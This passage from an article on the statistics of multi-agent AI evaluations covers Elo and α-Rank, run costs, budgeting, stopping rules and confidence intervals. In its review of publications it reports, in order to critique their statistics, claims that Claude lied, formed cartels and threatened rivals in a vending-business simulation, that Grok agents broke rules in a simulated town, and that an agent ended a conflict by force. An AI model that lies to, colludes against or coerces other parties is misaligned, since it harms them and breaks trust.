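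The choice of cells affects which of a rule's predictions a study can test. In the new study, the rule correctly predicted whether the team would beat the single agent in 10 of the 12 cells that were valid and clearly above or below 45%. All ten were above 45%, where always predicting a loss for the team would also have been correct. The team lost in both cells below 45% too, where the rule predicted a win. More cells with strong single agents would have added little evidence about that prediction.

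The simulated customer is also part of the configuration. When Yang and Shi replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.1 in that role, the team's gain with GPT-5 nano in the airline domain rose from +2.7 to +10.0 points. The 95% interval for the change was −3.3 to +18.0, so the increase may be due to chance. The team's design also limits the conclusion, since its planning agent couldn't see the tool descriptions and only about a quarter of its orders to change data were carried out as written.

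### What Elo assumes

Rankings are another way to draw conclusions about untested configurations. The *Elo* system, originally from chess, gives each player i a rating r_i and predicts

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400)).

A player rated 200 points higher should win 76% of the time. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 above C, then A should beat C 91% of the time, even if A and C have never played. Six ratings can therefore predict the results of all 15 pairings of six models.

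This saving requires strength to be *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how Elo can fail when strength is not transitive. Its data cover eight Go programs, including Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
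|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Each of these three programs usually beats one of the others and loses to the third. No single scale of strength can represent this cycle, and Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo requires strengths to add up on the log-odds scale, as well as transitivity. In one version of their three-player example, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Elo ranks player 2 first, even though player 1 is favored against both opponents. This is because Elo's ranking after a balanced round-robin always follows the average win rate, which is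 55% for player 1 and 70% for player 2. That ranking is right if the target quantity is success against a random opponent from this group, but wrong for predicting who wins when players 1 and 2 meet.

### Nash averaging and α-Rank

An Elo ranking depends on which opponents are included, so adding copies of a model can change it. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have the same average win rate, but adding a second copy of C puts B first and A last, even though no agent has improved.

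*Nash averaging* calculates the weights from the results. It uses a game in which two players each assign a probability to every agent, and the payoff is the expected log-odds of winning. The weights are an equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of probabilities that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most even one. It then scores each agent by its expected log-odds of beating an agent drawn with those weights. In the example, A, B and C each have a weight of one third. When a second copy of C is added, the two copies split C's third, and every agent still scores zero.

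The method protects against copies but not against sampling error. In another of the paper's examples, three agents form a cycle with a small advantage for agent 1. When this advantage passes a certain point, the weights jump from about one half each on agents 1 and 3 to 1 on agent 1, and agent 2's score drops from 0 to −1.5 log-odds. Near such a point, two equally careful studies could produce different results. The weights also come from an adversarial contest, so they need not resemble expected deployment. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports other counter-intuitive effects of making evaluations insensitive to repeated tasks.

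Nash averaging covers two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *α-Rank* also works for more players and for games in which everyone can gain. It treats every assignment of models to players as a point in a network and connects two points if only one player's model differs. A random walk then moves between them with probability

η (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ)),

where Δ is the switching player's gain, η is one divided by the number of possible switches, m is a population size, and α sets how strongly the walk favours improvements. With a very large α, it moves almost only when the switching player benefits. The share of time that the walk spends at each point gives the ranking, and in a cycle it keeps moving around the cycle.

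For the queue, the network has 7,776 points, each with 25 possible switches. The result describes which models users might drift toward if each considered only their own jobs. An assignment could rank highly because no user gains by switching alone, even if all five would finish more jobs under a different assignment.

### Sampling error in rankings

Both methods originally assumed that the evaluator knew the exact results of every pairing. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games α-Rank needs when results are noisy. In the version with infinite α, the ranking depends only on which of two choices gives the switching player a higher payoff. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, and every such difference is at least Δ. The ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if every assignment has more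 than

N = 8 (M/Δ)² ln(2|S|K/δ)

independent runs, where |S| is the number of assignments and K the number of players.

If six models play each other in pairs, there are 36 ordered assignments. With a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Δ is 0.2 if two models' win rates against the same opponent always differ by at least 10 percentage points. For 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,600 games per pairing, or 24,000 for all 15 pairings. Halving the smallest difference quadruples the number of games. By contrast, moving from two players to five raises the number of games per assignment by only 80%, but it multiplies the number of assignments by 216, from 36 to 7,776.

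For finite α, the theoretical bound is far too large for planning. One of its factors is already about 180,000 with four assignments. In Rowland and colleagues' simulations, however, about 1,000 games per assignment gave reasonably accurate rankings in a three-player poker game and a soccer game with ten agents. That is still about 100,000 games for the 100 ordered soccer pairings, while the multi-agent studies described earlier mostly had between 3 and 400 runs per configuration.

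The evaluator can save games by choosing pairings as results come in. Rowland and colleagues' adaptive method keeps a confidence interval for each payoff, stops testing a comparison when its two intervals no longer overlap, and uses further games for the rest. Close comparisons can still use up all the games. In the soccer game, which had 900 comparisons, some versions of the method used all 100,000 available games without resolving them. One rule kept testing the same pair until it was settled. Under a stricter error limit, this rule led to more mistakes overall because most other pairs received too few games. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) instead proposes choosing the game expected to reveal most about the final ranking, which avoids settling close comparisons that hardly affect it.

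Rowland and colleagues also give a method for calculating how much a ranking could change as the payoffs vary within their confidence intervals. The method searches within those intervals for the payoffs that would give an assignment its highest and lowest weight. Rankings varied more in poker than in soccer, probably because more of the poker payoffs were nearly equal. When payoffs are nearly equal, an evaluator with few runs can report a group of models as tied and use the remaining runs for comparisons that can be resolved with them.

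## What a run costs and how to divide a budget

Covering every configuration of the job queue would take 181,440 runs, and whether that is affordable depends on the price of one run. Most of that price is for input tokens, because a language model retains nothing between calls. At every turn, the program sends the agent its prompt and the entire conversation again, and the provider charges for all of it.

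Suppose n agents talk for T rounds. Each has a prompt of s tokens and writes one message of m tokens per round. In round t, an agent reads its prompt and the nm(t − 1) tokens that the group wrote in earlier rounds. The sum over all rounds and agents is

input tokens = n[nmT(T − 1)/2 + sT].

Once the conversation is much longer than the prompts, the number of input tokens grows with the square of both n and T. The output is only nmT tokens.

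The queue has 5 agents and 50 rounds. With messages of 300 tokens and prompts of 2,000, one run takes 9.7 million input tokens and 75,000 output tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. One run therefore costs about $20, including 75 cents for output. The 181,440 runs cost about $3.7 million.

*Prompt caching* reduces this cost by reusing text the model has already processed. For Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and each later use costs $0.10 per million. Only 377,500 of the queue's input tokens are new to the agent that reads them, and the other 9.3 million are repeats. With perfect caching, a run costs $2.62 and the full study costs about $480,000.

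| Agents | Rounds | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with perfect caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 9.7 million | $20 | $2.62 |
| 10 | 50 | 37.8 million | $77 | $8.85 |
| 5 | 100 | 38.1 million | $78 | $7.12 |
| 10 | 100 | 150.5 million | $304 | $25.23 |

Caching works only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same. Showing agents only the last ten rounds reduces the input to 3.8 million tokens, but the oldest visible message then changes every round. A run therefore costs about $8, three times as much as a cached run with the full history. Cutting the history also changes the configuration, because the agents no longer see their early agreements.

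The choice of model affects cost even more. Without caching, a run with five copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about $1, and the same run with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about $80. Reasoning tokens count as output, so 1,000 tokens of private reasoning per turn would add $2.50 to a Sonnet run and nearly double its cached price. *E2SIM* (2026), a simulation of everyday human behaviour, estimated its costs from logged token counts and list prices, counting reasoning as output. The actual bills were about 2% lower than the estimates.

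### What evaluators have paid

Published costs of multi-agent tests vary widely, partly because agents in some tests read very little. The experiments in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) cost $138.76 for 43,074 calls, nearly all to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the calls came from about 100 runs, costing roughly $1.20 each, in which 20 agents chose positions over 18 rounds. The average call had 387 input tokens, about a hundredth of the queue's average, because these agents saw the payoffs and their neighbours' positions instead of a growing conversation.

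The total was also low because each condition had only eight runs. Some conditions could end in either of two states, depending on the seed. If all eight runs of a condition end the same way, the other ending could still occur in up to 31% of runs.

Even long games are cheap to run with small models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that a complete game of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, costs about $1 with 24-billion-parameter models. Longer tasks with stronger models cost far more. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a group of agents plans and runs research experiments, and a single campaign on one task took 84 to 195 million input tokens and cost about $120 to $200.

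Anthropic published token counts, but not prices, for a swarm of 45 agents that searched 15 software projects for security flaws. The swarm used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for agents that searched separately. The chart counts tokens "sampled", which usually means tokens the models wrote, so the tokens they read would cost extra. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, the swarm's written tokens alone would cost $270, and 120 such runs would cost over $32,000. The swarm found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but about half of the swarm's flaws were outside the directories that the separate agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

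*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) gives a much broader picture, though only for agents working alone. It reports 21,730 test attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per attempt. An evaluation cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, a test of web navigation. On that test, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracies were only two percentage points apart. The researchers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected the evaluation to cost about $20,000.

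Repeated runs raise such totals quickly. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts to repair software, or about 426,000 per attempt. The nine runs per agent they recommend for detecting a 2-point difference would take 1.9 billion tokens. Token counts stay informative for longer than costs reported only in dollars, which soon become hard to interpret because prices change. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release.

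### Machines, time, graders and failed runs

Each run of Anthropic's conflict experiment occupied four virtual machines for up to four hours, so the 720 runs used up to 11,520 machine-hours. Anthropic charges $0.05 per hour for a container, a lighter kind of isolated environment. At that price the machines would cost less than $600, although full virtual machines may cost more.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. The 720 runs would take up to 120 days if done one after another. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, but they warn that providers' rate limits can distort the response times they measured. In a real-time multi-agent test, delays from these limits can also affect the result.

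Running the test environment can require its own hardware. In *Video2World* (2026), single agents build simulated worlds from videos. The paper estimates that testing nine systems takes about $9,700 in model calls, 1,044 hours of agent time, and 286 hours on a graphics processor for scoring.

Grading can cost nearly as much as the runs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments, calls to the ten agents under test cost about $50, and using two models to grade 400 transcripts on four criteria cost about $40. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgment at $5 and a model's at a cent or less. Multi-agent transcripts cost more to grade because they are longer. In the queue, the messages from one run total 75,000 tokens, so grading a run with Sonnet 5.5 would cost at least 15 cents.

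Failed runs cost money too. If 10% of runs crash near the end and the evaluator replaces them, the cost per usable run rises by 11%. Replacing them also biases the result if crashes are related to the outcome. Suppose 20% of queue runs collapse, and in half of these the overload also crashes the test program. Discarding the crashed runs lowers the observed collapse rate to 11%. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance which failures count as outcomes.

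### How many repeats of each scenario

An evaluator with a fixed budget can test more scenarios or repeat each one more often. Suppose a new scenario costs c_s to write and check, and a run costs c_r. With S scenarios and R runs of each, the budget is

B = S(c_s + Rc_r).

Write σ_s² for the variance between scenarios and σ_r² for the variance between runs of one scenario, including the grader's noise. The variance of the overall average is (σ_s² + σ_r²/R)/S. Substituting S = B/(c_s + Rc_r) gives

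Var = (1/B)[c_sσ_s² + c_rσ_r² + Rc_rσ_s² + c_sσ_r²/R].

Only the last two terms depend on R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

R = √(c_sσ_r² / (c_rσ_s²)).

The budget does not appear in this formula, so a larger budget should pay for more scenarios, each with the same number of runs.

In the earlier grading example, the variance was 144 between scenarios and 81 + 64 = 145 within them. If a scenario costs $100 and a run $20, the best R is √(5 × 145/144), or about 2.2. The next table shows what $6,000 buys.

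| Runs of each scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 42 | 84 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 37 | 111 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8 | 240 | 4.31 |

On a fixed budget, running each scenario 30 times instead of twice gives almost three times as many runs in total but nearly doubles the standard error. The standard error barely changes between one and five runs per scenario. Cheaper runs justify more repeats, and at the cached price of $2.62 per run, the best number of runs per scenario (R) is about six. If a program generates new scenarios for free, one run of each is best.

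*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derived the same formula and measured the variances for 16 models. Each model attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so repeats had little variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the queue scores above, the limit is 29%.

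In that study, running the same problem a second time is worthwhile only if a new problem costs more than about 3.5 attempts. Zhou and colleagues warn that tests with many turns, tools or inconsistent graders need their own measurements. Researchers running multi-agent evaluations can reuse the formula, but not these percentages.

If scenarios run out, it may be worth varying other settings before adding repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions to divide a budget among questions, prompt wordings and repeats. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to add the remaining 170 questions before any new wordings. Following this plan roughly halved the error. When each question was asked once with a single wording, the error did not change after the questions ran out.

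Runs need not be spread evenly over configurations either. If each run costs the same and all configurations have equal weight, the average is most precise when the number of runs is proportional to each configuration's standard deviation. Suppose one version of the queue has a standard deviation of 116 jobs and another has one of 27. Dividing 100 runs 81 to 19 gives a standard error of 7.1 jobs for their average, compared with 8.4 for an equal split. The unequal split is risky if the lower standard deviation comes from a small pilot, which may have missed a collapse.

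### When more scenarios are the wrong choice

The formula for R assumes that the scenarios are a sample from a larger population. If the conclusion covers only a fixed list of N scenarios, of which the evaluator draws S at random, the variance is

(1 − S/N)σ_s²/S + σ_r²/(SR),

and the first term vanishes when S = N. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best split between items and repeats for this kind of target. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use disagreements between repeated runs to bound the error. With 1,100 answers per configuration on a coding benchmark, their intervals were on average narrower than those from random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

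Comparisons between models also need more repeats than the basic example suggests. If both models face the same scenarios, the difficulty they share cancels out, and only variation in the gap between their scores matters. Suppose scenario averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, but the gap has a standard deviation of only 4. The between-scenario variance then falls from 144 to 16, while the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 2 × 145 = 290. Running both models once costs $40 in total, so the best number of repeats per scenario, R, is √(100 × 290 / (40 × 16)), or about seven.

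Adding scenarios does not correct for a grader that favours one model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats this bias as a separate source of variance that only additional graders reduce. If the gap between two models varies across graders with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error cannot fall below 3 points with one grader, or 1.7 with three, however many scenarios the evaluator adds.

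An average over scenarios may also be the wrong quantity to estimate. To learn whether the queue collapses once in a hundred runs under a particular load, the evaluator needs several hundred runs at that load.

### Pilots

A pilot can measure costs and variances and expose mistakes before the evaluator spends most of the money. Qian's pilot cost $8.76 and checked that the agents responded to rewards and used the information they received. Earlier attempts with smaller models had failed because the agents either did not respond or all gathered in one place. Qian also set a $160 spending limit in advance and saved every reply. When a computer had to be replaced halfway through, the new one reproduced the completed runs from the saved replies at no cost.

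Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their runs when they discovered that one scaffold contained real examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard its results. Reading the logs of a few pilot runs might have revealed this for much less money.

Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the variances with a pilot of two or three runs per problem. In their data, such a pilot on half of the problems estimated the intraclass correlation in the other half to within about 0.1 on average. A multi-agent pilot with five scenarios would be far less accurate than theirs, which covered about 50 problems.

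If the evaluator drops configurations that did badly in the pilot, the final estimates for the rest should use only new runs, for the same reason as with the apparent worst mix.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant saves runs but raises the false-alarm rate. If two models are equally good and the evaluator applies an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points in the study, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With 20 equally spaced tests, it is about 25%. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem because their guarantee holds only for a number of observations chosen beforehand, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

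If the evaluator plans five looks at the data, requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For 80% power, the evaluator must then allow for about 23% more runs than a fixed design needs, although the study will often stop before using them.

An *e-process* lets evaluators check the results after every run. It works like a bet against the hypothesis under test, with a stake that starts at 1. If the hypothesis is true, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

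Suppose an evaluator bets against the hypothesis that the queue collapses in at most 10% of runs, and suspects the rate is 40%. Each collapse multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each run without a collapse multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. At a true rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three collapses in the first five runs multiply the stake by 4³ × (2/3)², or about 28, and the evaluator can stop and reject the hypothesis.

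If the true rate is 40%, the stake takes about 12 runs on average to reach 20. A fixed one-sided test needs 13 runs for 80% power, so the e-process is only about one run shorter on average, but it will eventually detect the problem if the evaluator keeps going. If the true rate is 20%, the stake tends to shrink and may never reach 20, because the evaluator bet on a much higher rate.

A *confidence sequence* applies the same principle to intervals. With 95% probability, all of its intervals contain the true value, however often the evaluator checks the results. *CELEUS* (2026) combines e-processes with predictions from cheaper models and chooses which questions to ask next.

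These methods control false alarms, but the simple average at the stopping point can still be biased. In the example, an evaluator who stops after three collapses in five runs observes a rate of 60%, even if the true rate is 40%. A confidence sequence would show how uncertain the 60% estimate is.

Evaluators can also stop when an estimate is precise enough, rather than when it is statistically significant. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes such a method from the UK AI Security Institute. In an example with 200 test items and ten planned repeats of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the trials in nine settings and reached overall conclusions equivalent to those of the full evaluation. It samples more cautiously when success rates approach zero. Without such a safeguard, ten queue runs without a collapse could make the estimate look certain, because their observed variance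 is zero.

A multi-agent study with 50 runs in total has fewer runs to cut than a larger one. It can cut even fewer when the systems it compares perform similarly, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that such comparisons may need almost the entire benchmark.

### Removing luck from comparisons

If two configurations face the same random events, part of their luck cancels. With n matched pairs of runs, the difference between their averages has variance

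2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between runs that share the same events. In the queue, the evaluator could use the same random reading orders for models A and B. If this gives a correlation of 0.3, detecting a 100-job difference takes about 15 runs per model instead of 22.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, matched games in this way to compare programs that connect the same model to its tools. In each set of four matches, they fixed the random set-up, the tested agent's seat and the opponents. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole sets. The 72 matches in one comparison came from only nine sets in each of two games, so its conclusion depends on a few starting positions.

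Matching does not control the models' own sampling, and its effect weakens as two runs diverge. It can also fail if the program takes all its random numbers from one list, because a single extra request by one agent then shifts every later draw. Giving each round its own seed prevents this. Matched runs are then no worse on average than independent runs, unless the same event helps one model and harms the other, which makes ρ negative.

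A *control variate* removes luck within a single configuration. The evaluator measures some aspect of luck X whose average is known, and replaces the result Y by

Y − b(X − E[X]).

The best b multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y. At r = 0.6, the variance falls by 36%. In the queue, X could measure how favourable the random reading order was. The number of requests would be a bad choice of X for comparing models, because the models determine it. Adjusting for it could remove part of the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

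AIVAT, a method from poker research, extends this idea to every chance event in a game. After each card, it compares the estimated value of the new position with the average estimate over all cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference as luck. It does the same for the actions of players whose action probabilities are known. These corrections average zero whatever the quality of the value estimates, so poor estimates make AIVAT less useful but don't bias the result. When agents write free text, nobody can list every possible message and its probability, so an evaluator can apply AIVAT to random draws in the environment but rarely to the agents' actions.

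### Partial runs and cheaper models

Later rounds require more reading, so stopping a run early saves a larger share of the cost than the share of rounds skipped. Ending a queue run after round 25 saves 73% of the cost without caching, or 59% with perfect caching. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses reference answers and records of earlier agents to stop single-agent tests when further interaction seems unlikely to change the outcome. Predictions from old records may be wrong for a new model that recovers from situations where older ones failed. The evaluator can complete a random sample of the runs, measure the average prediction error and correct for it.

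Branching from saved states saves much less, because the branches share only the early rounds, which cost little. The first ten rounds of the queue account for about 5% of its cost. In the earlier example, where branches from round 10 had an intraclass correlation of 0.78, four branches give about as much information on the average collapse rate as 1.2 independent runs. AlphaLab's five repeated runs shared their early phases and repeated only the last, which normally uses 97% to 98% of all tokens. Sharing the early phases saved little money, and the repeated runs did not capture any variation from early decisions.

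Branching is more useful for rare outcomes. If 5% of runs reach a dangerous backlog and 40% of the branches from those states collapse, the estimated collapse rate is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. The evaluator can start most runs from the dangerous states, as long as the final estimate multiplies the branch collapse rate by the 5%.

A cheaper model can be used in place of an expensive one, but it may behave differently. For example, no one could have predicted from Qian's small models the abrupt switching between positions that Opus 4.8 showed later. A safer method is to run both models on some of the scenarios and only the cheap one on many more, then use the shared scenarios to correct the cheap model's average. This removes the bias, but it improves precision only if the two models' results are closely correlated.

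Run-to-run noise limits the correlation between the two models' results on the same scenario. In the grading example, half of the variance lies within scenarios, so if both models vary this much, the correlation cannot exceed 0.5. Suppose scenarios are free, an expensive run costs $20 and a cheap run costs $1. Spending $2,000 on 100 expensive runs gives a standard error of 1.70 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the best combination of both models for the same budget gives 1.66 points.

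## How uncertainty is reported

In Anthropic's conflict experiment, 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. If that means 118 runs, the 95% interval for the truce rate is about 94% to 99.5%. This interval accounts for random variation between runs of the same configuration, but not for differences between scenarios, prompts or agent mixes.

Variation between scenarios, which the reported uncertainty doesn't cover, can easily be larger than run-to-run variation. Suppose truce rates vary between conflict scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 98% rate then has a standard error of about 10 points as an estimate of the average over scenarios, compared with 1.2 points from run-to-run variation alone. The 120 runs can't show whether the real standard deviation between scenarios is 10 points or 2, because they all come from one scenario.

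The interval also depends on how a truce is defined. Anthropic reports that in some Mythos runs, one agent first ended the conflict by force, and the agents later undid this and agreed on a truce. These runs count as truces. Measuring how often the agents use force at any point would require a different count, which could be much less favourable.

### Choosing an interval

The textbook *normal interval* for a rate is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. It uses the observed rate to estimate the spread, which goes badly wrong when p is near 0 or 1. The *Wilson interval* instead contains every true rate from which the observed rate lies less than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated at that true rate. With z = 1.96, its ends are

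[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The table compares five methods. The exact interval is the one that gave 3% to 56% for the job queue in an earlier section.

| Method | 2 collapses in 10 runs | 0 collapses in 10 runs | 118 truces in 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −5% to 45% | 0% to 0% | 96.0% to 100.6% |
| Bootstrap of whole runs | 0% to 50% | 0% to 0% | 95.8% to 100% |
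| Wilson | 6% to 51% | 0% to 28% | 94.1% to 99.5% |
| Exact | 3% to 56% | 0% to 31% | 94.1% to 99.8% |
| Bayesian hierarchical | 4% to 27% | 1% to 18% | – |

The normal interval for a collapse rate can include impossible values, and it has zero width when no run collapses. If the true collapse rate is 10%, a 95% normal interval from ten runs contains the true rate only 65% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 93% of the time. The bootstrap interval also has zero width when no run collapses, because resampling those runs can never produce a collapse. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate, but is usually wider than necessary.

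A *Bayesian hierarchical* model treats the true rates of related configurations as draws from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution from all the configurations and pulls each one's estimate toward the overall average. In the table, the other versions of the queue have collapse rates that average 10% and follow a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18. Using this distribution as the prior has the same effect as adding 20 runs with two collapses. Combining it with the two collapses in ten runs gives a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 26, which has a mean of 13% and 95% of its probability between 4% and 27%.

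The interval is narrower because the model also uses evidence from the other configurations. If this version of the queue is unusually fragile, that evidence shifts the estimate in the wrong direction. A full analysis also has to estimate the common distribution, and with only a handful of configurations the result depends heavily on the evaluator's starting assumptions. But the model can give a range for an untested version of the queue (1% to 26% here), which none of the other methods can do. The last cell is empty because the conflict experiment has only one scenario.

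The Wilson interval is a good default for a rate from one configuration, and the t interval from earlier sections serves the same purpose for an average, such as the mean number of finished jobs. The hierarchical model becomes worthwhile once there are many comparable configurations.

### What recent publications give

Four examples show how much practice varies. The first is Anthropic's multi-agent post, which contains the conflict experiment. The second is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, which ran groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The third is Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson (2026) describes it in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The fourth is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the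 document that describes the new model and its tests.

| Source | Runs | Intervals in the text | Failed or excluded runs | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, multi-agent post | 120 or 400 per model in two experiments | None | No count | Models differ in how they handle conflict and shared information |
| Akkil and colleagues | "Several" per world, one shown | None | No count | Different models produce very different societies |
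| Anderson, on Vending-Bench Arena | No count | None | No count | Claude often lies and forms cartels |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, web search | No count of repeats | None | Leaked answers count as wrong | Teams score higher and finish sooner |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, rebuilding programs | 166 tasks | 95%, from the variance across tasks | 34 of 200 tasks excluded | Teams reach the same score sooner |

The multi-agent post gives run counts for two experiments, so readers can calculate those intervals themselves. Its game-building experiment is harder to judge. Anthropic varied the model, the prompt and the number of agents, and concluded that only Sonnet 5 both shared code between agents and got most of its changes accepted. The published figures average over three prompts, and the text mentions no repeats, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance variation between single runs.

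Akkil and colleagues built five towns of ten agents each. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, none in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, and three in the mixed town. They report that several repeated runs gave the same qualitative outcome each time. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs "several" means. An outcome that appears in three runs out of three could have a true rate as low as 37% (a one-sided 95% bound). With ten out of ten, the bound is 74%.

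Akkil and colleagues disclaim any ranking of models, but they draw stronger conclusions than one displayed run per town can support. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The paper calls this difference consistent with restraint by the surrounding agents. However, one of the mixed town's three Grok agents committed nine of their ten violations, and its three Gemini agents had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Agents with the same model in the same run therefore differed by about as much as Grok agents did between towns. The two Grok rates also cover different periods, because everyone in the Grok town was dead within four days. Neighbours may plausibly change an agent's behaviour, but testing this would require several mixed and several single-model towns, with each town counted as one observation.

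For Vending-Bench Arena, Anderson writes that Claude often "lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds", but he gives no figure for how often. A count of refused refunds would not be enough, because 300 refusals in one run are not 300 independent observations. He adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed certain training from Opus 4.8, but the strength of that evidence also depends on the missing counts. If the behaviour used to occur in half of all runs, five runs without it would happen by chance 3% of the time. If it used to occur in a fifth of runs, they would happen by chance 33% of the time.

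The Opus 5 card has the most careful statistics of the four, though only for one of its two benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a team of ten agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. If each system attempted each of the benchmark's 1,266 questions once and their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 1.0 to 5.2 points. Both systems answered the same questions, which probably makes the true interval narrower. However, the team was the highest-scoring of several multi-agent set-ups, so chance probably inflated its score slightly.

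In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic reports intervals for its scores on this benchmark based on the variance across tasks. With one attempt per task, such an interval includes both differences between tasks and the luck of each run. Anthropic left out 34 tasks because the original program passed less than 90% of the hidden tests. This exclusion depends only on the task, so it can't favour a team over a single agent. Anthropic also warns that these scores come from a pre-release configuration and are useful only for comparing set-ups with each other.

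### Multi-agent tests in system cards

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on Anthropic's tests of multi-agent search, and the one for Opus 4.6 gives a multi-agent BrowseComp score. Strictly speaking, then, Anderson was wrong to write in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards apart from some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card. However, the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tests also measure capability. Copies of one model work together on a task that a single agent could also attempt, so the tests do not measure what agents with different interests do to each other. Anderson's broader complaint that system cards reveal little about how groups behave still holds.

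His count also stops in August, before several new models were released. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, summarises its agentic safety tests as tests of the model in Anthropic's coding tool and in computer use. It is unclear from this summary whether the card also covers tests of groups of agents. The August finding should therefore not be taken to describe the newest cards.

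### Choices made after the runs

The same runs can give very different results depending on how they are counted. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. Most left failures out without showing how many there were, and others included them in the score without disclosing it.

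One example compares two agents, both built on the same version of GPT-4o, on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. One agent submitted no repair for 50 faults and the other for only 4. Counting missing repairs as failures puts the agents 15.6 points apart. Leaving them out reduces the gap to 13.3 points, because it drops more failures for the agent that submitted fewer repairs.

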